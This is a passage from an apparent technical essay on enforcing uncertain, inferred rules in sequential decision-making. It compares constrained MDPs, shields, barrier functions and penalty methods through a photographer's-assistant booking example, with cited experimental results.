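Under the standard method, failed runs accumulated almost no cost because the vehicle mostly stayed near the start. Under the new one, the vehicle failed while attempting risky shortcuts, and its successful runs had 1% to 24% lower cost. A version trained by reinforcement learning did worse than exact planning on every course except the simple one.

The photographer's assistant could similarly count a job's utility only if the job doesn't break the rule. The wedding would be worth 100 × 0.22 = 22 points, the Friday job 57.7 and the weekday job just under 40. With a budget of 0.05, the assistant would take the Friday job every time. This fits the idea that no fee could justify a breach, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because the wedding keeps some value from the chance that the rule may not exist. If the wedding's utility rose above about 262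 points, the assistant would start to gamble on it again.

### A slack is a budget

On the photographer's menu, a slack worked just like a budget. The same is true in general. Suppose the first objective is to minimise expected cost, the lowest achievable cost is C_min, and the slack is δ. The assistant keeps every policy with

C(π) ≤ C_min + δ

and picks the one with the highest reward. That is a CMDP with a budget of C_min + δ. It always has a solution, because the policy with the lowest cost satisfies it. A fixed budget below C_min has none, so the designer would have to decide separately what the assistant should do. Conversely, any budget B that is at least C_min corresponds to a slack of B − C_min. *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) also links the two problems, citing Pineda and colleagues, who proposed solving a lexicographic problem as a series of CMDPs.

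The equivalence holds only if the slack applies to the total cost of a plan rather than to each action separately. Because of this equivalence, lexicographic choice has the same problem with randomising. A slack of 0.05 selects the Friday job only if the assistant must choose a single option. If it can randomise, it will take the wedding 1.5% of the time, as it does with a budget.

### Budgets for an uncertain rule

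The calculations so far average the cost over the posterior. The wedding has an expected cost of 0.78 because there is a 78% chance that it breaks a real rule. The assistant could instead guard against the worst plausible rule, or require a chosen level of confidence that its constraint is strict enough. With a budget of 0.05, these approaches lead to different choices.

| Treatment of the uncertainty | Best policy |
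|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | 98.5% B, 1.5% A |
| Worst case: the rule against Saturday work is real | B |
| Worst case: the rule may also cover Friday evenings | 95.1% C, 4.9% A |
| Confidence of 22% or less | A |
| Confidence above 22% | B |

To guard against the worst case, a policy must meet the budget under every rule on a list of plausible rules. Each rule adds one linear constraint, so the problem remains a linear programme. If the only plausible rule is the one against Saturday work, the Friday job has a cost of exactly 0.05, which is the whole budget.

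The third row assumes that the Friday job certainly involves evening work. If the rule might cover Friday evenings, the Friday job is as bad as the wedding in the worst case, but it pays less. The assistant therefore switches to the weekday job and uses the rest of its budget on the wedding. Reading the rule more cautiously makes the assistant more likely to work on a Saturday, which is surely not what anyone would want.

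Uncertainty about the environment is harder to handle in this way. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which guarding against a range of transition probabilities creates a duality gap, so solving the dual problem no longer gives the true optimum. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. In *A dynamical neural network approach for distributionally robust chance constrained Markov decision process*, Xia, Liu and Chen (2023) guard against errors in the probabilities used to describe the uncertainty when the planner knows only some summary statistics of the uncertain quantities. For the photographer, the analogous step would be to use the highest credible posterior instead of a single estimate.

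Choosing a confidence level is much like choosing the cutoff for giving a rule priority. There is a 22% chance that the photographer has no rule, so an assistant that ignores the rule can be 22% confident that its constraint is strict enough. To be more confident, it has to act as if the rule were real. In general, an assistant that requires 90% confidence must follow any single rule with a posterior probability above 10%.

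### Learning a constraint that holds on average

Gaurav and colleagues infer constraints of the kind that a CMDP uses, which the demonstrator keeps on average but not necessarily every time. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. Find the policy with the highest reward under the current cost function, and add it to a collection.
2. Change the cost function to make the policies in the collection as costly as possible, while keeping the demonstrator's average cost within the budget.

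Each round adjusts the constraint so that the policies found so far violate it, unless they match the demonstrator's. Gaurav and colleagues prove that the process ends with the demonstrator's behaviour if no other policy earns the same reward. The practical version uses a weighted mixture of the collected policies in the second step, which is easier to compute but loses this guarantee. It also uses a penalty instead of an adjustable multiplier, because the multiplier made training oscillate.

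In four simple simulated tasks, the constraint learned by Gaurav and colleagues' method had a mean squared error of 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for one earlier method and 0.12 to 0.31 for another. Their method assumes that the reward is known and learns only one constraint. They expect it to learn a different constraint if the demonstrator behaves suboptimally, one that makes the behaviour look optimal.

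A constraint on the average can accommodate a photographer who has accepted one Saturday job in twenty, which Scobee and Sastry's model of a hard rule can't. But the assistant might then treat one Saturday in twenty as an allowance and use it for the best-paid weddings, even though the photographer made the exception for a friend. Gaurav and colleagues suggest learning limits on the probability of a breach as future work. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* takes such limits as given and learns the transition probabilities.

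### Learning a constraint with a chosen confidence

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose how confident to be that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one. For each course of action, the method estimates a distribution over a feasibility score between 0 and 1. It then uses a low quantile of this distribution, where earlier Bayesian methods used the mean. For 90% confidence, this is the value that the true score has a 90% chance of exceeding.

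This makes the constraint stricter when there is little data. For example, a beta distribution with parameters 4 and 1 has a mean of 0.8 and a 10% quantile of 0.56. With parameters 40 and 10, which represent about ten times as much evidence, the mean is still 0.8 but the quantile rises to about 0.73. More demonstrations can therefore relax the constraint without lowering the confidence. If the resulting policy earns too little reward, the user can collect more demonstrations or accept less confidence.

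Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots and two highway-driving tasks, repeating each experiment 50 times. With the confidence set at 70%, the share of runs that broke the true constraint fell below 30% on every robot task except balancing a pendulum, where all the methods performed poorly. For a walking robot, at 80% confidence, that share eventually fell below 20% with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and more demonstrations led to higher reward. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both breaches and reward.

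These results are encouraging, but 70% confidence in a constraint does not mean a breach rate below 30%. A policy that follows the constraint may never break the true rule if the constraint is strict enough, or may break it on every run if the constraint is too loose. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee a policy without breaches, and that it assumes a known reward and demonstrators who make no mistakes.

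## Shields and action filters

A CMDP policy can stay within its budget and still occasionally accept a Saturday wedding. A shield checks each action before the assistant carries it out, and removes or replaces any it forbids. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) defines a shield as a map from each state to the set of allowed actions. If the photographer's shield forbids any job with more than a 1% chance of Saturday work, the allowed actions for Monday's inbox are accepting the weekday job and accepting no job.

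### Masking, replacing and projecting

The planner, the part of the assistant that looks for the best option, may still rank the wedding highest. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways to block that choice.

| Method | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | The planner can choose only from the allowed actions | The planner sees C and D, and takes C |
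| Replacement | The shield swaps a forbidden action for an allowed one, either at random or from a fixed fallback plan | The planner proposes A, and the shield substitutes D |
| Projection | The shield substitutes the allowed action closest to the proposed one | The planner agrees to shoot until 1 a.m. on Saturday, and the shield changes this to midnight |

Projection needs a measure of distance, which may not exist for a list of separate options. If a wedding job is blocked, for example, it isn't clear whether a weekday job or no job is closer to it.

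Replacement can waste a good option. Here it gives up the weekday job's 40 points. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) suggests that the planner submit a ranking instead of a single action. The shield then carries out the highest-ranked action it allows. With the ranking A, B, C, D, this is the weekday job.

The evidence on which method works best is mixed. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), agents trained with a mask outperformed agents trained without a shield and corrected by one afterwards. The corrected agents may have learned strategies that relied on forbidden actions. Krasowski and colleagues applied all three methods during training on two simulated balancing tasks, and replacement did best on average. Whether the shield is present during training may therefore matter more than which method it uses.

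### Why a shield must look ahead

An action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state in which every action breaks one. Suppose the assistant signs a contract on Monday for a Friday party, and the contract requires the photographer to stay until the last guest leaves. Signing doesn't break the rule against Saturday work. But if the party is still going at midnight, the photographer can only honour the contract by working on Saturday. A shield that checked only the next step would let the assistant sign.

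Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres. Once the inlet valve opens, it must stay open for at least three seconds, and up to two litres a second may flow in. Opening it at 94 litres could therefore fill the tank, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres, although nothing has overflowed yet.

They find the forbidden actions by treating the problem as a game against the environment:

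1. Mark every state in which the rule is already broken.
2. Mark any other state in which every action could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.
4. In each unmarked state, allow only the actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

This requires a model of what could happen, but it can be much simpler than the real environment as long as it includes every relevant possibility.

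Many newer shields check only a fixed number of steps ahead. Brorholt and colleagues varied this number in several simulated tasks. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. In "gravity", it must collect rewards near a gravity well without crashing into it.

| Steps checked | Crossroads: unsafe runs | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe runs | Gravity: reward |
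|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

At the crossroads, looking 75 steps ahead was no safer than looking six ahead, because the agent had to commit to a road before the shield could detect enough of the danger. In the gravity task, looking further ahead gradually reduced crashes, but the agent lost most of its reward.

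A shield doesn't need to examine every possible future if it has a reliable way back to safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) uses a simple backup controller that can keep a system within a known safe region. The shield allows the planner's action only if the backup controller could very probably return the system to that region within a set number of steps. The Friday party would pass this test if the contract let the photographer hand over to a colleague at midnight and a colleague was very likely to be free.

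### What "minimally restrictive" means

A shield is minimally restrictive if it forbids only actions that could endanger safety. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields have this property, but only relative to the rule and the model. If the model is too coarse to rule out an accident after some action, the shield blocks that action even if the accident could never happen. The inferred rule could also be broader than the one the person holds. A shield that wrongly extended the photographer's rule to Friday evenings could block every Friday party and still be minimally restrictive.

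A shield that tolerates no risk can be both safe and minimally restrictive. On the photographer's menu, it would leave only D (no job). *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that a shield can't always be both when some risk is acceptable.

Their counterexample can be restated in terms of bookings. Suppose the photographer will tolerate at most a 50% chance of working next Saturday. Either a bakery or a museum will offer a job that day, with equal probability. Planning to accept only the bakery's offer, or only the museum's, stays within the limit. Planning to accept whichever offer arrives exceeds it, because the photographer would then be certain to work.

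When the bakery calls, the shield can check the planner's proposal to accept, but not what the planner would have done if the museum had called. If the shield allows both acceptances, it permits the plan that breaks the limit, and if it forbids either one, it blocks a plan that respects the limit. The same argument works for any limit strictly between 0 and 1.

Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes that the planner would take the worst action in the situations that did not arise, so it blocks both jobs. An optimistic shield assumes the best action and allows both. In their experiments, the pessimistic shield permitted the same actions as one that tolerates no risk, and the optimistic shield blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. A third option is to choose one of the two jobs in advance and allow only that one. This shield is safe, and allowing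 any further action would make it unsafe, but the choice between the bakery and the museum is arbitrary.

### Shields built from learned models

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* avoids the bakery problem by making the planner specify how it will divide its remaining risk among the possible next states. For example, the planner could allot all of it to the bakery's call and none to the museum's, and the shield would enforce that split. The paper proves that every policy the shield permits is safe and that, under certain conditions, the best permitted policy earns nearly as much as the best safe one.

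The paper mainly addresses the problem that engineers rarely know the transition probabilities. Its method learns an interval for each probability from samples and evaluates every plan using the worst values in those intervals. If five of the photographer's last 100 Friday jobs had run into Saturday, the best single estimate would be 5%, but a standard 95% interval would run from 1.6% to 11.3%. Multiplying by the rule's probability of 0.78 gives a violation probability of 0.039 at the single estimate and 0.088 at the top of the interval. A shield with a limit of 0.05 would therefore allow the Friday job if it used the single estimate and block it if it used the top of the interval.

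In experiments on three simulated tasks, each in two versions, shields built on single estimates often fell short of the required safety level when samples were small or moderate. Shields built on intervals reached that level wherever they could be constructed, but they earned less reward until they had more data. Each evaluation used only 15 runs, repeated for three training runs, so a small shortfall could be due to chance. The theory gives a better reason to prefer intervals, since a single estimate does not account for the uncertainty of a small sample.

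Brorholt and colleagues also use intervals, but they collect the data while the agent is working. Their adaptive shield starts very cautious and recalculates its limits every 1,000 runs. By default, it allows an action if the agent could still have at least a 95% chance of staying safe for the next 100 steps under the worst plausible probabilities. If no action qualifies, it allows those closest to the safest one available. In the gravity task, about 4% of runs were unsafe with the default shield, compared with 99.2% without a shield.

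*ProSh* needs no explicit model. It gives the agent a budget for expected cost and tracks how much remains. A neural network called a cost critic estimates the lowest future cost achievable after each action. When a plan would exceed the remaining budget, the shield chooses randomly between the plan and the action with the lowest estimate, with probabilities set to stay within the budget. If the photographer's planner proposed the wedding with a budget of 0.05, the shield would choose the wedding 6.4% of the time and no job otherwise. This kind of shield therefore has the same problem with randomising.

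The guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. If its largest error is Δ and the cost discount is γ, the expected cost can exceed the starting budget by up to 2Δ/(1 − γ). With an error of 0.01 and a discount of 0.99, the excess can reach 2, which is far too much if each broken rule costs 1. On six simulated robot tasks, *ProSh* did better than this worst case might suggest. It stayed within the limit throughout training on two tasks and after a few steps on two more. On the other two, its average cost was below the limit, but individual runs could exceed it. The only competing method that was reliably safe on those two tasks earned very little reward.

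All three methods deal with uncertainty about how the world will change, but not with uncertainty about the rule, which somebody supplies. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* takes the rule as a logical formula, Brorholt and colleagues take it as a set of safe states, and *ProSh* takes it as a cost signal and threshold. Data on a thousand more Friday jobs would show how often they run into Saturday, but not whether the photographer would ever accept that.

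### Learning what to forbid from demonstrations

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, come closer to the assistant's problem by learning the forbidden states from behaviour. A control barrier function B assigns a number to each state, and the states with B at or above zero form the safe set. The filter requires every action u in state x to satisfy

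Ḃ(x, u) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0

where Ḃ is the rate at which B changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the safe set, B can fall quickly. Near the edge it can fall only slowly, and at the edge it can't fall at all. If the proposed action breaks this condition, the filter substitutes the closest action that meets it, which is a form of projection.

Yang and Sibai use a form of ICRL to label states as safe or unsafe, then train the function on those labels. They start from a controller that pursues the task and ignores safety. The table compares the results with those of a barrier function trained on the true labels.

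| Task | Collisions: learned labels | Collisions: true labels | Success: learned labels | Success: true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0.0% | 0.0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor drone | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

The learned labels worked almost as well as the true ones for the pendulum and the car, but much worse for the drone. A slower version of the training reduced the drone's collisions to 9.3%. Two earlier methods of learning from demonstrations had collision rates of 66% and 75%.

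Two of the method's weaknesses matter for the photographer. Like Shah and colleagues' method, it marked harmless places as forbidden if no demonstrator had visited them, in this case the open space far from the point robot's obstacle. Its results were also highly sensitive to the threshold for labelling a state unsafe, which Yang and Sibai set between 0.3 and 0.6 depending on the task. They suggest choosing the threshold by testing on validation data. Measuring collisions requires knowing where the obstacles are, but the assistant has no equivalent knowledge of the photographer's rule.

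### Two shields for an uncertain rule

The simplest way to enforce an uncertain rule with a shield is to turn the shield on when the rule's posterior probability reaches a threshold. Suppose one shield for the photographer turns on at 80% and then blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of Saturday work. Another shield is always on and blocks any action with a violation probability above 5%. In both cases, the planner takes the best action that the shield allows.

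| Refusals so far | Posterior probability of the rule | Shield with a switch at 0.8 | Shield with a violation limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | A: Saturday wedding | B: Friday job |
| 20 | 0.78 | A: Saturday wedding | B: Friday job |
| 21 | 0.797 | A: Saturday wedding | B: Friday job |
| 22 | 0.81 | C: weekday job | B: Friday job |

The switch causes the same kind of jump as a cutoff for lexicographic priority, because it treats a posterior of 0.797 as 0 and one of 0.81 as 1. At the 22nd refusal, the assistant skips the Friday job and gives up 60 points. That job's violation probability is about 0.04, between those of the wedding and the weekday job.

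A shield that limits the violation probability uses the posterior itself, so an option that is unlikely to break the rule can remain available when the rule is probably real. Its choice can still jump. With a limit of 0.04 instead of 0.05, this shield would also switch from the Friday job to the weekday job at the 22nd refusal, but the assistant would give up only 20 points, and the Friday job's risk would be close to the limit.

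The second design blocks the wedding even before the first refusal, because the prior probability of 0.3 is already above 0.05. An assistant that starts with the same suspicion about Sundays or regular clients would block that work too, without any evidence from the photographer's behaviour. For a single choice, the shield is equivalent to a CMDP budget of 0.05 without randomising, and the threshold is as hard to justify as the budget.

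Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't limit the total risk, so twenty Friday jobs would all pass the shield despite a 50% chance that at least one broke a real rule. Heck and colleagues make the same criticism of a common type of shield that checks each step separately. In one of their examples, three steps that each carry a 10% risk can result in a 27% chance of failure overall.

Goodall's shield deals with this by dividing a total risk allowance among the steps. If the photographer's assistant spread an allowance of 0.05 evenly over 50 bookings, each could have a violation probability of at most 0.001. The weekday job would still pass, but the Friday job would not.

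### How a mistaken shield hides its own mistake

Suppose the photographer has no rule against Saturday work but dislikes it enough to refuse 90% of offers. After 22 refusals, the shield with the switch starts blocking Saturday jobs. If the photographer had kept answering the offers, they would have had an 88% chance of accepting at least one of the next twenty, which would have shown that there was no rule. Because the assistant now declines every offer, the photographer has no chance to accept one.

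The posterior then stays at 0.81 as long as the assistant doesn't count its own refusals as evidence. If it mistakenly counted them as the photographer's, its own enforcement of the rule would raise the posterior to 0.97 after another twenty offers.

Wrongly allowing an action is easier to discover than wrongly blocking one. If the assistant books a wedding and the photographer does have a rule against them, the photographer will probably object as soon as the booking appears in the calendar. Over time, the photographer would correct most rules that are too weak but few that are too strict, so the assistant would tend to become too cautious.

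Brorholt and colleagues found a similar problem in their simulations. A cautious shield can't distinguish an action known to be dangerous from one that nobody has tried often enough, so it may block safe actions and prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show they are safe. In an aircraft task, the default shield left the agent slightly less safe than no shield: 8.3% of runs were unsafe with it and 7.3% without it. They explain that the agent found an imperfect route early on, and the shield then kept it there because the less familiar alternatives looked riskier.

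Their remedy is to let the agent ignore the shield when it explores, which it does on 5% of steps by picking an action at random from the full list. When they restricted exploration to allowed actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the tasks. This is reasonable in a simulation, but an assistant that accepted Saturday jobs at random to test a rule would break the rule whenever it was real. It would be safer to show the photographer some of the blocked offers and ask.

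### The case for shields

The main advantage of a shield is that its guarantee holds whatever the planner has learned. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a shield can correct a finished policy that nobody can retrain, and that the planner needs no information about the shield. Goodall's safety proof likewise requires no assumptions about the learned policy, which could be any neural network. By contrast, an assistant trained to avoid Saturday work but given no shield might pass every test and still accept a Saturday wedding if the request was unfamiliar. A shield would block the booking as long as it correctly classified the request as Saturday work.

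The guarantee covers only the rule in the shield, so the shield enforces a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one. But a shield is easy to inspect. The photographer could read "no paid work on Saturdays, and no job with more than a 1% chance of running into one" in a few seconds and say that it was wrong. The same mistake would be much harder to spot in a multiplier of 54 or the weights of a neural network.

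## Large penalties

A penalty subtracts M points from any option that breaks the rule, so the assistant can go on maximising a single score. Unlike a shield, it leaves the option available. Suppose the photographer's rule is certain and jobs never move or run over. The Saturday wedding is worth 40 points more than the Friday job, so any M above 40, whether 41 or 41 million, makes the assistant take the Friday job, just as a hard constraint would.

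The size of the penalty M matters more when the options carry different risks. For the assistant to prefer the safer of two options, M must exceed the difference in their utilities divided by the difference in their chances of a breach. The assistant will therefore decline the weekday job only if M is above 40,000. This equals the weight that reproduced the lexicographic order and is a thousand times the penalty that ruled out the wedding.

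### A bound for plans with several steps

In a longer plan, an unsafe course of action may pay well for some time before it fails. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, work out how large the penalty must then be. They assume that actions have predictable results, that somebody has specified the unsafe states, and that once failure is inevitable it happens within H steps. After a failure, the agent stays in the unsafe state and loses m points at every step. All other rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and γ is the discount. The derivation compares the best possible unsafe course with the worst possible safe one:

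1. An unsafe action can earn at most r_max for H steps and then loses m forever, which comes to [r_max(1 − γᴴ) − mγᴴ] / (1 − γ).
2. A safe action leaves open a course that never fails, which is worth at least r_min / (1 − γ).
3. The second amount is larger than the first if m > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

Suppose bookings are worth between 0 and 100 points, the discount is 0.99, and a bad contract leads to Saturday work within 10 bookings. Then m must exceed 10.6. The agent incurs this penalty at every step from the failure onward, so the total, discounted to the time of the failure, is about 1,060 points. If the contract could take 100 bookings to lead to Saturday work, the total would have to be about 17,300.

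Thomas and colleagues used the bound to train four simulated robots to move forward without accidents such as falling over. Their method earned at least as much reward as earlier safe-learning methods, with far fewer accidents. When they set the penalty by hand instead, larger values led to fewer accidents but slower learning.

The proof doesn't extend easily to random outcomes. Thomas and colleagues outline a version in which an action counts as unsafe if its probability of failure is at least p, and any such action fails within H steps with probability at least q. Their condition requires qγᴴ to be greater than p. But q can't exceed p, so if rewards are never negative, no finite penalty meets the condition. A better proof wouldn't let a penalty enforce a cutoff at 5%, because the penalty lowers an action's value by almost the same amount for a 4.9% risk as for a 5.1% risk.

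Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, avoid the problem by aiming for the lowest achievable probability of failure instead of a cutoff. They consider tasks that end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. Their "Minmax penalty" is the reward

min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D/K}

where D is the longest time, on average, that any policy takes to finish. K measures how much the agent's choices affect safety, and is roughly the smallest difference between any two policies in the chance of a safe ending. They prove that if unsafe endings earn less than this, every optimal policy makes an unsafe ending as unlikely as possible. The reward range multiplied by D limits what an agent could gain by taking a risk. Dividing by K allows for the fact that a slightly riskier policy incurs the penalty only slightly more often.

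For the photographer's menu with a certain rule, D is 1, K is 0.001 and rewards range from 0 to 100, so the Minmax penalty is 100,000 points. With this penalty, the assistant would take no job. A penalty of 50,000 would have the same effect here, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues go too far in stating that any penalty below the Minmax penalty leads to unsafe policies.

Calculating D and K exactly would mean examining every policy, so the agent estimates the penalty from the highest and lowest values it has found so far. In a small grid with a lava square, agents with small fixed penalties often ended up in the lava and agents with large ones took longer to learn, while the estimated penalty struck a good balance between avoiding lava and learning quickly. In a harder navigation task, the agent using the estimated penalty had far fewer collisions than agents using two methods based on cost limits,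 although it earned less reward.

### Infinite penalties

To enforce a limit on a total, such as one working Saturday a year, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, add the cost so far to the state and penalise only the courses of events that exceed the limit. The agent maximises

expected reward − M × Σ P(τ)C(τ)

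where the sum covers every course of events τ whose total cost C(τ) is over the limit. If M is infinite, the best policy must give each of these a probability of zero. They prove that this is equivalent to a worst-case constraint, provided that some policy can satisfy it.

If the penalty is infinite and every policy has some chance of breaking a rule, every policy has an infinite expected loss. This can happen when the photographer has promised an agency to take some job, and the assistant then has no reason to prefer the weekday job to the wedding. With a large finite penalty, it would still choose the weekday job.

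But a finite penalty guarantees only that a breach is unlikely. On the photographer's menu, taking no job scores zero, so the assistant will choose another option only if its utility is at least M times its violation probability. No option is worth more than 100 points, so the option it chooses has a violation probability of at most 100/M. With M at 2,000, for example, that probability can't exceed 5%. Jiang and colleagues prove a similar result for whole plans. Their limit replaces the 100 points with the difference between the best reward without the constraint and the best reward under the worst-case constraint. In both cases, the limit approaches zero as M grows but stays above zero for any finite M.

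### Exact and smooth penalties

The shape of a penalty matters as well as its size. Suppose the photographer is at a Friday party and each hour of work after midnight is worth 50 points. If the penalty is M points an hour, staying x hours past midnight is worth 50x − Mx, so any M above 50 makes it best to leave at midnight. Such a penalty is called exact because a finite weight gives the same answer as the constraint. The threshold of 50 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier.

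A quadratic penalty never quite achieves this. The photographer's score is then 50x − Mx², which is highest when x = 25/M. The best plan is to stay for 30 minutes after midnight when M is 50, three minutes when M is 500, and 18 seconds when M is 5,000. Some overtime is always worthwhile because the first moments after midnight add almost no penalty, so the breach disappears only as M goes to infinity. A logarithmic barrier, which grows without bound as midnight approaches, instead makes the photographer leave early.

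Programmers still use smooth penalties because learning algorithms usually improve a policy by following the slope of its score. With an exact penalty, that slope changes abruptly at the limit. With M at 5,000, each extra hour adds 50 points before midnight and subtracts 4,950 after it. A learner that adjusts the finishing time in proportion to the slope would move slowly towards midnight, overshoot, and then jump back 99 times as far as its last step.

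Belouadah and colleagues warn that the large weights that exact penalties need can amplify errors in the estimated slope. They also compared other kinds of penalty on nine simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25. A logarithmic barrier method exceeded the limit on eight tasks. A method that penalises only policies over the limit, and learns how strongly to penalise them, stayed within it on eight. But its costs on the five movement tasks were only 11 to 19, and on eight of the nine tasks it earned less reward than their own method, which combines a quadratic penalty with an adjustable multiplier.

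### Why very large penalties are hard to learn with

In theory, a larger penalty should reduce breaches, or at least not increase them, but training is less predictable. Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, trained a running robot not to jerk its joints back and forth, and a robot arm not to use too much force. The table gives average rewards and breaches per run.

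| Penalty weight | Runner: reward | Runner: breaches | Arm: reward | Arm: breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,459 | 80.6 | −6.28 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 2,055 | 73.1 | −6.55 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 2,524 | 62.3 | −5.28 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 1,495 | 43.3 | −8.36 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 639 | 16.7 | −13.44 | 0.00 |

The arm had already stopped breaking its rule at a weight of 10, so the larger penalties only made it worse at its task. At a weight of 1,000, the runner had lost three-quarters of its best reward and still broke the rule about 17 times per run. A weight of 10 improved the reward for both robots, so keeping a rule does not always make a robot worse at its task.

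Quint and colleagues explain that when the penalty is large compared with the reward, a learner may become too cautious early in training and then explore too slowly. Rare large penalties also make averages unreliable. Suppose the rule were certain, M were 50,000, and an assistant had to learn the value of the weekday job by trial and error. One job in a thousand would incur the full penalty and the rest none, for an expected penalty of 50 points per job. The assistant would need about 25,000 jobs to estimate that average with a standard error of 10 points.

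A fixed weight is unlikely to suit every task. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied a related weight, which sets how much an agent adds to its predicted costs to allow for errors in its model. In 100 randomly generated grids, the same fixed weight was too low for some and too high for others. An agent that raised the weight when its costs exceeded the limit, and lowered it when they didn't, had no breaches in any grid.

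On a running task with a speed limit, fixed weights of 0 and 0.1 led to frequent breaches, and a weight of 10 often prevented the robot from learning to run. The adaptive version broke the limit in fewer than 2 of its 100 training runs. But Ma and colleagues could measure the true cost after each run, which the photographer's assistant can't do.

### Penalties for an uncertain rule

When the rule is only probable, the expected penalty is M times the probability of a violation. The table shows each option's utility minus its expected penalty when the rule has a probability of 0.78.

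| M | A: Saturday wedding | B: Friday job | C: weekday job | D: no job | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92.2 | 59.6 | 40.0 | 0 | A |
| 100 | 22.0 | 56.1 | 39.9 | 0 | B |
| 1,000 | −680 | 21.0 | 39.2 | 0 | C |
| 10,000 | −7,700 | −330 | 32.2 | 0 | C |
| 100,000 | −77,900 | −3,840 | −38.0 | 0 | D |

The assistant chooses A if the penalty M is below about 54, B up to about 523, C up to about 51,000, and D beyond that. The same three thresholds appeared as multipliers in the constrained MDP, where the algorithm adjusts the penalty to fit a budget. They are inversely proportional to the probability of the rule. If that probability were 0.34, the assistant would switch at about 124, 1,200 and 118,000.

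A designer who wanted to guarantee the safest choice under a rule known with certainty might set M at 100,000, the Minmax penalty. A one-in-a-thousand chance of violation then carries an expected penalty of 100 points, as much as the wedding is worth. Suppose the assistant also gives a probability of 0.1% to a rule against working for regular clients. It would turn down every job worth less than 100 points from a regular client, although the photographer has done nothing to suggest such a rule.

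### A moderate penalty as a price

A defender of penalties could reply that M should reflect how bad a breach would be, rather than be as large as possible. A large enough benefit could then outweigh the penalty. M doesn't have to be exact, since any value between 54 and 523 selects the Friday job.

Mistakes about the posterior also do less harm with a large penalty than with a cutoff. With M at 100, the assistant takes the wedding after five refusals and the Friday job after six, but after five the two options score almost the same (57.94 and 57.90). An assistant that overlooked the sixth refusal would lose only about 2.4 points of expected score by taking the wedding. By contrast, the shield that switched on at a posterior of 0.8 lost 60 points of utility at a single refusal.

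One can also infer the penalty M from the photographer's choices. The photographer knows whether the rule is real, so the relevant risks are 5% for the Friday job and 0.1% for the weekday job. Choosing the Friday job would imply that M is below about 408, and choosing the weekday job over no work would imply that M is below 40,000.

One objection is that a finite penalty doesn't make a rule hard. Even if the photographer had confirmed the rule, an assistant with the penalty M set at 100 would accept a Saturday wedding worth more than 155 points. A larger M would only increase the fee needed for the assistant to accept.

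A compromise is possible on this menu. With M at 10,000, the assistant would reject any Saturday wedding worth less than about 7,800 points, or about 10,000 if the rule were certain, and would still take the weekday job. That may be close enough to a hard rule for someone whose best offers are worth a few hundred points. But the compromise works only because the weekday job's risk is small. If the chance of Saturday work were 1% instead of 0.1%, the expected penalty would be 78 points and the assistant would turn the job down. The designer therefore has to know the likely range of fees and risks in advance.

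### Learning penalties from demonstrations

In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) infer the penalties instead of choosing them. They start with a known reward for the task and learn a second reward that explains the demonstrations. The penalty for a place, an action or another feature is the difference between the two rewards. Training raises the penalty for a feature when the current model overestimates how often the demonstrators encounter that feature, and lowers it when the model underestimates this.

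This works best when the demonstrators sometimes accept the penalty. If they never do, a larger penalty always fits at least as well. In the model where dislike alone leads the photographer to refuse 90% of offers, a penalty that divides the odds of accepting by 20 would make twenty straight refusals about 90% likely. An infinite penalty would make them certain, so maximum likelihood favours it, but the refusals are only weak evidence for it over the finite penalty.

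To compare penalties across tasks with different scales, Glazier and colleagues convert each one into a probability that a constraint exists:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(penalty − σ)/σ))

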